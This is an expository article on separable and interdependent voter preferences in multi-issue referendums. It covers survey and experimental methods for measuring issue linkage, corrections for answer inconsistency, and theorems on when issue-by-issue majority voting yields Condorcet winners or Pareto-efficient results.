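| Bundle | {1}: 4 points | {2}: 4 points | {1,2,3}: 2 points | {2,3}: 1 point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 001 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 011 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 101 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 010 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
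| 110 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The voter opposes issues 1 and 2 because {1} and {2} are worth 4 points each. The other two groups are worth only 3 points together and can never reverse either preference, so both issues are separable.

Because of the 2 points for {1,2,3}, she wants issue 3 to fail if issues 1 and 2 both pass or both fail, and to pass if only one of them passes. Her preference on issue 3 therefore depends on both of the others, so {3}, {1,3} and {2,3} are not separable.

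That leaves {1,2}. Without the last column, 100 would tie with 010, and 101 with 011, so this pair would still be separable. The single point for {2,3} breaks the first tie in favour of issue 1 passing and the second in favour of issue 2 passing. Her preference on the pair now depends on issue 3, so only {1} and {2} remain separable. Beveridge and Calaway obtain the same ranking with six groups and fractional weights, which follow from a general formula.

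Their theorem covers every nested pattern, including some that no cubic ranking can produce. It does not cover the dessert voter, whose separable sets {1,3} and {2,3} overlap without either containing the other. *Constructing Admissible Voter Preferences with the Voter Basis* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2020) extended the method to patterns that are closed under unions as well as intersections. This still excludes the dessert voter, because {1} and {2} are separable for her but {1,2} is not. The only proof that her pattern is possible is an explicit ranking that produces it. No general solution seems to have appeared since.

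### Why the counts do not describe real voters

All the probabilities above assume that every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call *impartial culture*. This assumption poorly describes how people form opinions. Under it, whether a voter wants a new library if the sewer bond passes is independent of whether she wants it if the bond fails, but most people who want a library probably want it either way. The 1-in-420 figure therefore measures how strong a condition full separability is. Every voter in an electorate could still meet that condition, and finding out how many do requires evidence about actual voters.

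The counts also leave out voters who are indifferent between some bundles. A voter who cares about only one of the ten questions on a ballot has fully separable preferences, but the table omits her because her ranking contains ties.

The counts also put voters who narrowly fail in the same category as voters whose every choice depends on the others. In a talk titled *Separable Preferences and Referendum Elections* (2007), Hodge described separable preferences as both rare and sensitive to small changes. Swapping two neighbouring bundles in a fully separable ranking makes it fail the mirror test, unless they are the middle two, because those rows no longer match their mirror rows. With three issues, six of the seven possible swaps have this effect, and with five issues, 30 of 31 do. The dessert voter's ranking, for example, is only one swap short of full separability.

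## How to measure interdependence in an electorate, and what surveys have found

In a 2004 survey, about half of the Americans questioned changed their answer on taxes depending on what happened to education spending. Only about 3 percent changed their answer on background checks for gun owners depending on whether assault weapons were banned. Some of these changes reflect real interdependence, but others occur because people answer inconsistently, so measuring interdependence requires telling the two apart.

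### Asking about one issue under each outcome of another

The most direct method is to ask what a voter wants on one issue under each outcome of the other. An organiser might ask whether the city should build the stadium if it gets a team, and whether it should if it does not. If the voter's answers differ, and both are accurate, her preferences are interdependent.

Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, used such *conditional questions* in the 2004 survey. They asked respondents what should happen to federal taxes if the government cut education spending by 25 percent, and what should happen if it raised spending by 25 percent. The seven possible answers ran from a 50 percent tax cut to a 50 percent tax rise. Lacy and Niou counted the two issues as complements for respondents who wanted higher taxes when spending was higher, and as substitutes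 for those who wanted lower taxes in that case. For issues with no natural direction, such as privatising Social Security, the labels depend on the wording of the question.

A complete survey of this kind would be very long. A voter's preference on one issue can depend on a second issue without the reverse being true, so the survey has to ask about each pair of issues in both directions. Ten issues form 90 ordered pairs, which take 180 conditional questions, two for each pair. Lacy and Niou had 20 minutes per respondent, so they paired each of their twelve issues with just one other and could not detect links outside those pairs.

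Conditional questions about single issues also miss some interdependence among three or more issues. The dessert voter, for example, would appear to have separable preferences on all of these tests. To find her interdependence, an interviewer would have to ask whether she prefers syrup or milk, once with ice cream and once without.

Asking people to rank complete bundles would reveal all of this, but it is practical only for two or three issues. Rankings are also sensitive to small mistakes, since swapping two neighbouring bundles usually makes a separable ranking nonseparable.

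### What question order reveals

Someone who answers an ordinary survey question has to assume something about the issues it leaves out. *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (Lacy 2001) models how people do this. In the model, a respondent assumes that a second issue will stay as it is until the interviewer mentions it. Once she has answered a question about it, she assumes that the outcome she asked for will happen. The order of the questions therefore changes her answer only if her preference on one issue depends on the other and the outcome she asked for differs from the status quo.

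Wikisum's *Lacy*, a set of anonymous student notes on the paper, gives an example from the Cold War. Many Americans wanted American journalists to have free access to Communist countries, but would admit Communist journalists to the United States only in return. Such a person might refuse to admit Communist journalists if asked about them first, but agree if she had already asked for American access.

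The journal printed Lacy's paper without any of its "not equal to" and "greater than or equal to" signs, which made the formal result unreadable. Lacy restated the result and proof in *Errata* (2001). None of the corrections affected the survey figures.

Lacy tested the model with a telephone survey of a random sample of residents of Franklin County, Ohio. *Identifying and Measuring Conditional Policy Preferences* (Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than a quarter of respondents had interdependent preferences on seven of his ten pairs of issues. Nearly half wanted taxes to rise or fall with spending on crime prevention, whereas views on abortion depended little on other issues. One link ran in only one direction, as in the stadium example. Support for welfare payments to poor families with children was higher if abortion was restricted, but support for abortion rights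 barely changed with the level of welfare funding. According to Wikisum, 37 percent of respondents wanted a party to control Congress only if a particular party held the presidency.

Lacy found order effects on the issues where many people had interdependent preferences, and none where most people's preferences were separable. People with interdependent preferences also changed their answers more when the question order changed, while their level of political information made little difference. Lacy (2001) reported two survey experiments in a companion paper, *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses*, and found that interdependence explained the order effects but political information, partisanship and ideology did not.

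These findings count against the view that order effects come mainly from people who know little about politics and have no real opinions. However, the Ohio survey's measure of political knowledge was rather crude. According to Wikisum, it consisted of three questions: what Al Gore's job was, which party controlled the House, and which party was more liberal.

The shifts Lacy found in the sample as a whole are stronger evidence than the result for individuals. A person who answers erratically will often give different answers to two conditional questions, and will also change her answers between question orders. Erratic answering alone could make people who look interdependent also look unstable. But it would push answers in both directions equally, so it would not shift the average answer when the order changed.

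Question order also has limits as a measure of interdependence. If two issues are complements for some people and substitutes for others, the shifts in their answers can cancel out. Someone who is happy with the status quo on the first issue will not shift, however interdependent her preferences are. An order effect can have other causes, such as a wish to sound fair after granting one side a favour.

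Asking conditional questions might itself lead people to link issues. Lacy, in *Does Answering Survey Questions Create Nonseparable Preferences*, tested this by asking respondents which issues came to mind when they thought about one of eight randomly assigned issues. They then answered questions on thirteen political issues, including some questions that explicitly linked issues. Finally, they listed what came to mind for a different issue from the same eight. The lists did not differ from those at the beginning, which suggests that the questions had not created lasting associations. Respondents could still make up a link when asked a conditional question and forget it soon afterward.

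### Experiments that vary the other issue

A researcher can avoid asking anyone the same question twice by randomly assigning each respondent an outcome for the other issue. Half of the respondents say whether they want the stadium with a team, and the other half say whether they want it without one. If everyone's preferences are separable, support should be about the same in both groups.

Druckman and colleagues used this approach in two experiments on reopening schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 19,057 and 16,128 respondents. In the first, some people said whether they supported reopening, and others said whether they would support it if a randomly chosen source, such as the Centers for Disease Control or their state's governor, called it safe. In the second, the researchers varied whether rapid testing was mandatory and whether local case numbers had risen or fallen. They also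 asked one group to imagine that the virus no longer existed.

They estimated that most respondents would be more supportive of reopening if they had reason to think it was safe. Credible sources and local case numbers had larger effects than safety measures at the schools. Supporters of Joe Biden and people who followed public health advice closely responded more to the conditions. This is mostly conditional support in a broader sense than interdependence, because case numbers and expert assurances are evidence about the risks of reopening. Mandatory testing, however, is a second policy that voters could decide on.

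In a *conjoint experiment* on several issues, each respondent chooses between two bundles whose features the researcher draws at random. To estimate the interaction between team and stadium, the researcher calculates how much a stadium raises a bundle's chance of being chosen when the bundle includes a team, then subtracts the same figure for bundles without a team. A positive result suggests that the two issues are complements on average.

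An interaction does not prove that anyone's preferences are interdependent, because two issues can be complements for a voter who wants each one regardless of the outcome on the other. A safer test uses only pairs of bundles that differ only in the stadium. A separable voter makes the same choice whether both bundles include the team or neither does, so a difference in the share choosing the stadium between these two cases is evidence of interdependence.

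Both kinds of experiment measure averages. If the team's arrival makes the stadium attractive to one group and unattractive to an equally large group, the average will not change. Each person also sees only some of the conditions, so the researcher has to infer whose preferences are interdependent from the answers of similar people. Druckman and colleagues used machine learning for this.

### Estimating interdependence from votes

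Researchers can also infer interdependence from which parties people vote for. Stoetzer and Zittlau, in *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, did this with a *weighted distance model*, which places voters and parties in a space of policy positions. Let $v$ be a voter's ideal position and $p$ a party's position. The party's utility for her is

$$U = -\sqrt{(p-v)^T A\,(p-v)},$$

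where $A$ is a symmetric matrix of weights. With two dimensions, write $d_1 = p_1 - v_1$ and $d_2 = p_2 - v_2$ for the distances, with their signs. The formula becomes

$$U = -\sqrt{a_{11}d_1^2 + a_{22}d_2^2 + 2a_{12}d_1d_2}.$$

The diagonal terms $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ measure how much each dimension matters. The off-diagonal term $a_{12}$ measures interdependence. If it is zero, the voter wants the same position on each dimension whatever position the party takes on the other. If it is positive, a departure in one direction on the first dimension partly offsets a departure in the opposite direction on the second, so the dimensions are substitutes. If it is negative, they are complements.

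This matches the earlier test for two yes-or-no issues, because the formula without the square root gives $u(11) + u(00) - u(10) - u(01) = -2a_{12}$.

Stoetzer and Zittlau applied the model to three elections, using an economic left-right dimension and a cultural liberal-conservative one. The degree of interdependence below is $a_{12}/\sqrt{a_{11}a_{22}}$, which ranges from −1 for perfect complements to 1 for perfect substitutes.

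| Election | Voters | $a_{11}$ (economic) | $a_{22}$ (cultural) | $a_{12}$ | Degree (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 1979 | 529 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1) |
| United States 2008 | 1,133 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.67 (0.19 to 1) |
| Germany 2009 | 619 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.49 (0.06 to 0.85) |

The two dimensions were substitutes in all three. If an American voter must choose among parties that are all one unit to her economic right, her preferred position on the cultural dimension moves by $-a_{12}/a_{22}$, or about 0.45 units, in the liberal direction. She would prefer a party somewhat more culturally liberal than she is to one that matches her cultural views exactly.

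Accounting for interdependence also changed the apparent importance of each dimension. In the Dutch election, a model that assumed separability gave the cultural dimension no weight. In the American election, such a model made cultural issues look clearly more important than economic issues, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the model that allowed for interdependence.

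The evidence for interdependence is strong in the Dutch case and weak in the German one, where the fuller model fits only slightly better. Even in the Netherlands, the fuller model raised the expected share of correctly predicted votes only from 49 to 50 percent. The Dutch estimate that the issues are perfect substitutes also means that voters were in effect choosing along a single line, and people who judged parties only by an overall left-right label would produce the same pattern.

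These results provide little evidence about particular ballot questions, because Stoetzer and Zittlau built the two dimensions by statistically combining answers on many issues. $a_{12}$ also depends on how one draws the axes, and some rotation always makes it zero. Stoetzer and Zittlau assumed the same matrix for every voter, so the model cannot show how many people have interdependent preferences. They cite similar research on officials by Finke and Fleig, in which the spending preferences of participants in Council of the European Union bargaining depend on the policy outcomes they expect.

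### How many separable voters look interdependent by mistake

People often give different answers to the same question. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) measured this by repeating a two-option question within a single survey, with other questions in between. The repeated question was usually a choice between two hypothetical candidates. They report that earlier researchers had used this design with 9,472 people, none of whom mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 of Jenke and King's own surveys, an average of 23.0 percent of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

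Better-written questions may not make survey answers much more consistent. Jenke and King rewrote four questions from a major election survey to follow best practice, and none of the changes significantly affected how often people switched answers. They argue that much of the inconsistency comes from how people make decisions. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time was the best strategy, but 45 percent split their votes.

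This inconsistency can make separable voters look interdependent. Suppose a respondent gives an answer other than her usual one with probability $p$ each time, independently. She changes her answer between two identical questions if she slips on exactly one of them, which has probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

Setting this equal to 0.23 gives $p \approx 0.13$. Suppose that 1,000 people all have separable preferences and answer two conditional questions about the stadium, one with the team and one without. Each person's true answer to both questions is the same, so the two questions work like one question asked twice. About 230 people will give different answers and appear to have interdependent preferences. If the survey also asks about the team with and without the stadium, about 407 will give different answers on at least one issue, since $1 - 0.77^2 \approx 0.407$.

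Lacy found that more than a quarter of people were interdependent on most pairs of issues, but a rate of about 25% could come almost entirely from inconsistent answers.

But an inconsistency rate of 23 percent is too high for some policy questions. Lacy reanalysed surveys from the 1950s to the 2000s that questioned the same people repeatedly, and reports in *Research Profiles and Databases* that fewer than 10 percent changed their positions significantly, although this leaves out small changes. On six of the twelve issues in the 2004 survey, fewer than 23 percent changed their answer, so the rate of inconsistency cannot have been 23 percent on every question. Some people may have remembered their first answer, and many probably have firm views on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

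The organiser therefore needs to measure inconsistency in the same survey, with the same kind of question. One way is to split the sample in half at random. One half answers a question about the stadium with a team and, later, a question about the stadium without one. The other half answers one of these questions twice, with the same number of other questions in between.

Let $d$ be the share of the first half who change their answer, $r$ the share of the second half who do, and $\theta$ the true share of interdependent voters. An interdependent voter's answers should differ, but inconsistency hides this with probability $r$. A separable voter's answers should match, but they differ with probability $r$. So

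$$d = \theta(1-r) + (1-\theta)r, \qquad \theta = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}.$$

The table gives the corrected share of interdependent voters for several values.

| Changed answer between the two conditions ($d$) | If 5% change on a repeat ($r$) | If 15% do | If 23% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 14% | 4% |
| 35% | 33% | 29% | 22% |
| 45% | 44% | 43% | 41% |

The correction matters most when the observed share is small. It assumes that separable and interdependent voters are equally inconsistent, and it needs a fairly large sample. With 500 people in each half, an estimate of 22 percent from the last column has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

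The repeated question should be conditional. A plain question about the stadium doesn't specify whether there will be a team, so an interdependent voter might imagine a team the first time and no team the second. Her answers would then differ because of the interdependence the organiser is trying to measure, and the correction would wrongly subtract it.

In experiments that compare randomly assigned groups, inconsistency instead makes interdependence look smaller than it is, because it moves every group's answers towards an even split and so shrinks the differences between groups. If everyone mistakenly gives the wrong answer 13 percent of the time, those differences shrink by about a quarter.

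### Which pairs of issues are linked

The 2004 survey did not repeat its conditional questions, but the direction in which people's answers changed can partly make up for this. A separable respondent who answers inconsistently is as likely to move up as down, so inconsistency should add about equally to the apparent complements and substitutes. Any difference between the two must come from people with interdependent preferences, and its size is a minimum estimate of how many there are. The table applies this method to the percentages that Lacy and Niou report.

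| Issue | Depending on | Complements | Substitutes | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Education spending | 46.7 | 7.2 | 53.9 | 39.5 |
| Education spending | Taxes | 42.2 | 8.2 | 50.4 | 34.0 |
| Medicare spending | Defence spending | 18.5 | 17.6 | 36.1 | 0.9 |
| Defence spending | Medicare spending | 12.2 | 22.3 | 34.5 | 10.1 |
| Immigration | National health care | 8.6 | 16.2 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
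| Free trade | Privatising Social Security | 14.8 | 8.7 | 23.5 | 6.1 |
| National health care | Immigration | 2.3 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 13.5 |
| Assault weapons ban | Background checks | 4.2 | 9.5 | 13.7 | 5.3 |
| Privatising Social Security | Free trade | 6.3 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Same-sex adoption | Same-sex marriage | 6.8 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex adoption | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
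| Background checks | Assault weapons ban | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

Each row rests on between 448 and 628 respondents, so the gaps have margins of error of up to about five points.

Preferences on taxes and education spending are clearly linked. At least a third of respondents wanted the two to move together, and Lacy's result for taxes and spending on crime prevention is consistent with this. National health care and immigration are the next most strongly linked pair, perhaps because some people did not want to extend insurance to new arrivals.

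The results for Medicare and defence are harder to interpret. More than a third of respondents changed their answer on Medicare spending, but they split almost evenly between the two directions. Some may have seen the programmes as competing for the same money, while others wanted both to grow together. Inconsistent answers would produce the same even split, and without a control question there is no way to tell how many of the changes they account for.

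Preferences were least interdependent on same-sex marriage, adoption by same-sex couples and background checks, and abortion in the Ohio survey fits the same pattern. Most people seem to hold views on these questions that do not depend on what else the government does. A shared subject is a poor guide to whether preferences on two measures are interdependent. Marriage and adoption by same-sex couples are closely related, as are the two gun measures, yet people treated the measures in each pair as largely separate. A financial link is a better guide, at least when one measure would pay for the other.

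Lacy and Niou also found more interdependence among ideological moderates on nine of the twelve issues. On taxes, 59.5 percent of moderates changed their answer, compared with 48.5 percent of other respondents. This agrees with a guess by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker about the Californian propositions. However, several differences are under two points, and moderates may simply answer less consistently.

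Even the large figures for taxes and spending may overstate how many people would change a yes-or-no vote. The survey had seven possible answers, and any change between them counted as interdependence. For example, someone who wanted a 10 percent tax rise under one condition and a 25 percent rise under the other is listed in the table as interdependent, but she would vote yes either way if the ballot question were only whether to raise taxes.

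## What issue-by-issue majority voting guarantees when preferences are separable

If every voter has separable preferences and votes sincerely, issue-by-issue majority voting picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. If none exists, a majority always prefers some other bundle to the result, and with three or more issues there may even be a bundle that every voter prefers to it.

### The theorem and its proof

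Suppose all the issues are yes-or-no questions, the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two bundles. The *majority bundle* is the bundle that issue-by-issue voting picks.

Suppose a bundle differs from the majority bundle on some issue, and we change it to match the majority bundle on that issue alone. A majority voted for that side of the issue, and because these voters are issue-separable, they prefer the change whatever the rest of the bundle contains. The changed bundle therefore beats the original, so the original is not a Condorcet winner. Since this holds for every bundle other than the majority bundle, the majority bundle must be the Condorcet winner if there is one.

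When preferences are separable, switching one issue at a time to the majority's choice turns any bundle into the majority bundle, and each new bundle beats the one before it. For example, if the majority bundle is 111, then 100 beats 000, 110 beats 100, and 111 beats 110. The majority bundle therefore belongs to the *top cycle*, the smallest set of bundles whose members all beat every bundle outside it. Otherwise, a sequence of such switches starting inside the top cycle would have to leave it at some step, and a bundle outside would beat one inside, contradicting the definition.

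Kadane (1972) proved both results in *On Division of the Question* and credited James Crook and Charles Goetz with conjecturing the first. According to Miller (1977), in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, R. E. Park had already shown in 1967 that both results hold for yes-or-no issues when voters' payoffs are additive.

The majority bundle cannot be the Condorcet loser, because it beats every bundle that differs from it on one issue. It also cannot be the last choice of most voters. An issue-separable voter ranks a bundle last only if she disagrees with it on every issue, and fewer than half of the voters disagree with the majority bundle on any given issue.

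The theorem also holds when some voters' preferences are interdependent. The proof requires only that, on each issue, a majority wants the winning side however the other issues are decided. The remaining voters can have any preferences. If 60 percent of an electorate like the one in the 2004 survey voted for background checks, at least 57 percent would want them with or without an assault weapons ban, because only about 3 percent changed their answer. On taxes, so many people changed their answer that an unconditional majority is barely possible.

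### When a majority prefers another bundle

Suppose that five people vote on whether to build a swimming pool (first issue) and a library (second issue).

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One | 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 00 |
| Two | 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 11 ≻ 01 |
| Two | 01 ≻ 00 ≻ 11 ≻ 10 |

All five voters have separable preferences. Each project passes by three votes to two, so the town builds both. But four of the five would rather have neither, because each of them wants one project and cares more about avoiding the other. So 00 beats 11, although 11 beats 10 and 10 beats 00. There is no Condorcet winner, and Kadane's second result is uninformative here because all four bundles belong to the top cycle.

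The economist Anthony Downs called such a group a "coalition of minorities". Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, worked out when such a coalition can succeed on two issues. Some voters win on both issues, some lose on both, and the rest, the split voters, win on one and lose on the other. More voters always win on both than lose on both. A majority can therefore prefer the complement of the result only if more than half of the split voters care more about the issue they lost than about the one they won.

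Usually it takes far more than half. Suppose that the winning side has a share $p$ of the voters on each issue, and that opinions on the two issues are statistically independent across the electorate. If a share $F$ of the split voters care more about the issue they lost, the complement beats the result when

$$(1-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)F > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

| Winning side on each issue | Split voters who must care more about the issue they lost |
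|---|---|
| 55% | more than 60% |
| 60% | more than 71% |
| 65% | more than 83% |
| 70% | more than 97% |
| 71% or more | impossible |

In the last row, more than half of the voters get the outcome they prefer on both issues, so the result is the Condorcet winner whatever the other voters prefer.

### The paradoxes of Anscombe and Ostrogorski

With three issues, a majority can prefer the complement even if everyone cares equally about all of them. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives an example with five voters whose favourites are 111, 111, 100, 010 and 001. Each issue passes by three votes to two, yet the last three voters lose on two of the three issues. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that a majority of voters can lose on a majority of issues in this way.

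The same five people now choose between a party that promises 111 and one that promises 000, and each votes for the party she agrees with on more issues. The second party wins by three votes to two, although a majority rejects its position on each issue. This is *Ostrogorski's paradox*, named after Moisey Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties. It implies that there is no Condorcet winner, because 000 beats 111, the only outcome that could be one.

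The two paradoxes involve the same voters here, but they can occur separately if the winning party only has to be on the unpopular side of most issues. With favourites 110, 110, 100, 010 and 000, the majority bundle is 110. The party promising 000 beats the one promising 111 despite taking the unpopular side on two of the three issues, but only one voter disagrees with the majority bundle on most issues.

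Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three-fourths of the voters across the issues. His follow-up, *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*, generalises the rule. If the winning sides average at least $1-\alpha\beta$ of the voters, then at most a share $\beta$ of the voters can disagree with more than a share $\alpha$ of the results.

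The proof works by counting losing votes. With $N$ voters and $K$ issues, the condition allows at most $\alpha\beta NK$ losing votes. If more than $\beta N$ voters each lost on more than $\alpha K$ issues, the total would exceed that limit. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one half gives the three-fourths rule. If the winning sides average 90 percent of the vote, at most a fifth of the voters can lose on most issues.

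The same kind of count can show that a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose that voters rank bundles by how many issues go their way, and that each issue is decided by a majority of at least three-fourths. On the issues where the issue-by-issue result differs from another bundle, at most a quarter of the votes were losing votes. Any voter who does not prefer the result cast losing votes on at least half of those issues. Such voters are therefore at most half of the electorate, and less than half if the number of voters is odd, so the result beats every other bundle.

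### When everyone prefers another bundle

Suppose three voters' favourite outcomes are 100, 010 and 001. Each voter scores the issue she wants to pass at 3 and each of the others at −1.

| Bundle | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every issue fails by two votes to one, but all three voters prefer 111 to 000, so the result is Pareto-dominated. Kadane describes the reverse case, in which three measures all pass and leave everyone 40 cents poorer, because each measure taxes a different voter a dollar and gives the other two 30 cents each.

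With two issues and an odd number of voters, the voters cannot all prefer another bundle to the result. A majority agrees with the result on each issue, and two majorities of the same electorate must share at least one voter. The result is that voter's favourite bundle, so she does not prefer any other.

With more issues, the argument still works if the losing sides add up to less than the whole electorate, because then at least one voter won on every issue. That requires the winning sides to average more than two-thirds of the voters for three issues, and more than 90 percent for ten.

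Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, proved that a voting rule avoids dominated results for all issue-separable voters exactly when its result always matches somebody's ballot. If no ballot matches, every voter has lost on at least one issue. If each voter cares more about an issue she lost than about all the others together, they all prefer the opposite result on every issue. An organiser with access to the individual ballots can therefore check whether any of them matches the result on every issue. If one does, the result is not dominated.

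They also looked for rules that always pass this test, among those that treat all voters alike and decide every issue in the same way. No such rule exists if there are three or more issues or an even number of voters. For example, if two voters vote 10 and 01, each issue gets one yes and one no, so the rule must decide both issues the same way. The outcome is then 11 or 00, and neither is anyone's favourite. With two issues and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only such rule.

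### Why no other way of deciding each issue separately does better

Economists call a rule *efficient* if it never picks a Pareto-dominated bundle. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, proved that treating voters unequally, or using different rules for different issues, hardly helps. They write about elections for several seats, but a yes-or-no issue is equivalent to a seat with two candidates. They assume that:

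- voters are issue-separable, have no ties in their rankings and vote sincerely;
- the rule decides each seat using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that seat;
- there are at least three seats, or two seats with at least three candidates for one of them;
- the rule must be efficient for every possible combination of such voters.

The only rule that meets these requirements is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets her favourite for every seat.

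Two yes-or-no issues illustrate part of the proof. Suppose everyone starts out opposed to both, and voters switch to yes on both one at a time. Suppose also that the first issue passes once three voters have switched, but the second needs four. After three switches, three voters want 11 (yes on both), the rest want 00, and the result is 10. Voters of both kinds may prefer 01 to 10, so the result may be inefficient. An efficient rule must therefore change both decisions when the same voter switches. Majority voting does this, but with three or more issues only a dictatorship is efficient in every case.

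The theorem's efficiency standard may be too strict to be useful. A dictatorship meets it only because any change from the dictator's favourite result would make the dictator worse off, which gives other voters no reason to support a dictatorship. In a large electorate, as Benoît and Kornhauser acknowledge, almost any result will be some voter's favourite, and then it is not dominated. This defence of issue-by-issue voting weakens as the number of issues grows. On a ballot as long as California's in 1990, there are far more bundles than voters, so it's quite possible that the winning bundle matches nobody's ballot. Even then, the result is dominated only if every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

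Efficiency is easier to guarantee if we know more about how voters weigh the issues. If they rank bundles by the number of issues that go their way, majority voting is efficient. Any bundle that everyone preferred would have fewer losing votes in total, but majority voting already minimises that total.

Benoît and Kornhauser describe another case, in which all voters agree on the issues' order of importance and each issue outweighs all the less important ones combined. With yes-or-no issues, the outcome of issue-by-issue voting is then the Condorcet winner. Any other bundle differs from that outcome on at least one issue, and the majority on the most important of those issues prefers the outcome to the bundle.

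Cuhadaroglu and Laine (2012), in *Pareto efficiency in multiple referendum*, consider ways of extending a yes-or-no ballot to a ranking of all bundles. Under a mild technical condition, they identify the largest class of separable extensions for which issue-by-issue majority voting is always efficient. As the number of issues increases, this class becomes a negligible share of all possibilities.

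### How strongly voters must care about the issues they lose

One can reply that dominated results require implausibly large differences in how much voters care about different issues. In the three-voter example, each voter wins on two issues and loses on one, so the result is dominated only if each voter cares more than twice as much about the lost issue as about either of the others.

With more issues, smaller differences in intensity are enough. Suppose that eleven people vote on eleven issues, each issue is decided by six votes to five, and each voter loses on exactly five. If a voter cares equally about all the issues she lost and equally about all those she won, she prefers the complement as soon as a lost issue matters more than 1.2 times as much to her as a won one. Unanimous regret is unlikely because this has to be true of every voter. A majority that prefers the complement is much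 easier to get, and in Anscombe's example it requires no differences in intensity.

Kadane's figures on American state constitutions suggest that such majorities may occur in practice. Between 1967 and 1969, five states put a complete revision to the voters as a single question, and all five failed. Four other states divided theirs into 37 questions, of which 35 passed. Kadane's explanation is that most voters favoured each reform but a few strongly opposed it, and a single question united these opponents. If so, some of the states that divided their revisions may have adopted a set of reforms that a majority would have rejected as a whole. The evidence is weak because the states voted on different texts, and the divided revisions may simply have been more popular.

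### Whether vote trading can repair the result

Voters who care about different issues can try to trade votes. In the three-voter example, voter 1 can support the second issue in return for voter 2's support on the first. This changes the result from 000 to 110, which both prefer but which is the worst possible outcome for voter 3.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that vote trading lets people express how much they care about each issue. Miller's 1977 article explains that, with separable preferences and yes-or-no issues, a majority can gain by jointly changing its votes exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Any bundle it agrees on will then lose to another, so trading does not make majority cycles disappear, contrary to Tullock's claim. For example, once voters 1 and 2 have agreed on 110, voters 1 and 3 both prefer 100. Voters 2 and 3 then prefer 000, the original outcome,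 to 100. Smaller groups can sometimes gain from a trade even when a Condorcet winner exists, at the expense of the majority that preferred it.

Trading can still end when majorities cycle. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that for any separable preferences, a finite number of trades can reach a vote allocation that prompts no further trade. In the example, suppose voters 1 and 2 actually hand over their votes, so that voter 2 casts two votes on the second issue. Voters 1 and 3 can no longer outvote voter 2 on that issue, and 110 is stable.

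If any group may trade, the final result is also Pareto optimal. But it is guaranteed to be the Condorcet winner, when one exists, only if there are two issues or three voters. In an earlier paper, *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm*, Casella and Palfrey (2015) ran a laboratory experiment in which stability helped to predict the final distribution of votes, but the evidence for their model of the trading process was weak. Casella and Macé (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and concluded that trading or selling votes is typically inefficient.

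Vote trading is therefore an unreliable remedy even in a committee. It is hardly possible in a referendum with a secret ballot, because nobody can check whether a partner voted as promised.

### What an organiser may claim for the result

The table assumes yes-or-no issues, issue-separable voters, sincere ballots and no ties.

| Claim about the result | What else it requires |
|---|---|
| It is the Condorcet winner if there is one | Nothing |
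| No majority wants to reverse any single decision | Nothing |
| Fewer than half of the voters rank it last | Nothing |
| It is not Pareto-dominated | One ballot that matches it on every issue, which always exists with two issues and an odd number of voters |
| Most voters did not lose on most issues | Winning sides that average at least three-fourths, or a direct count from the ballots |
| It is the Condorcet winner (two issues) | A majority that prefers it to its complement |
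| It is the Condorcet winner (any number of issues) | Matching ballots from more than half of the voters, or enough evidence about how voters weigh the issues |

The ballots alone cannot show that the result is the Condorcet winner unless more than half of them match it exactly. If fewer do, an organiser who wants to claim that it is the Condorcet winner has to ask voters to compare whole bundles.

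## Choosing a voting rule under which honest votes are safe

Under issue-by-issue majority voting, a voter with issue-separable preferences never gains by voting against her own wishes. Many other rules are also strategyproof for such voters, and all of them decide each issue separately. But with three or more issues, the only strategyproof rules that never pick a Pareto-dominated bundle are dictatorships.

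### Why honest votes are safe when preferences are separable

Suppose a voter with separable preferences wants the first issue to pass but considers voting no. Her vote on that issue cannot affect any other issue. If the other votes already settle the first issue, voting no changes nothing. If her vote decides it, the issue fails and the other outcomes stay the same, which she likes less whatever those outcomes are. Misstating her wishes on several issues is a series of such changes, none of which helps her, so she doesn't need to guess how anyone else will vote.

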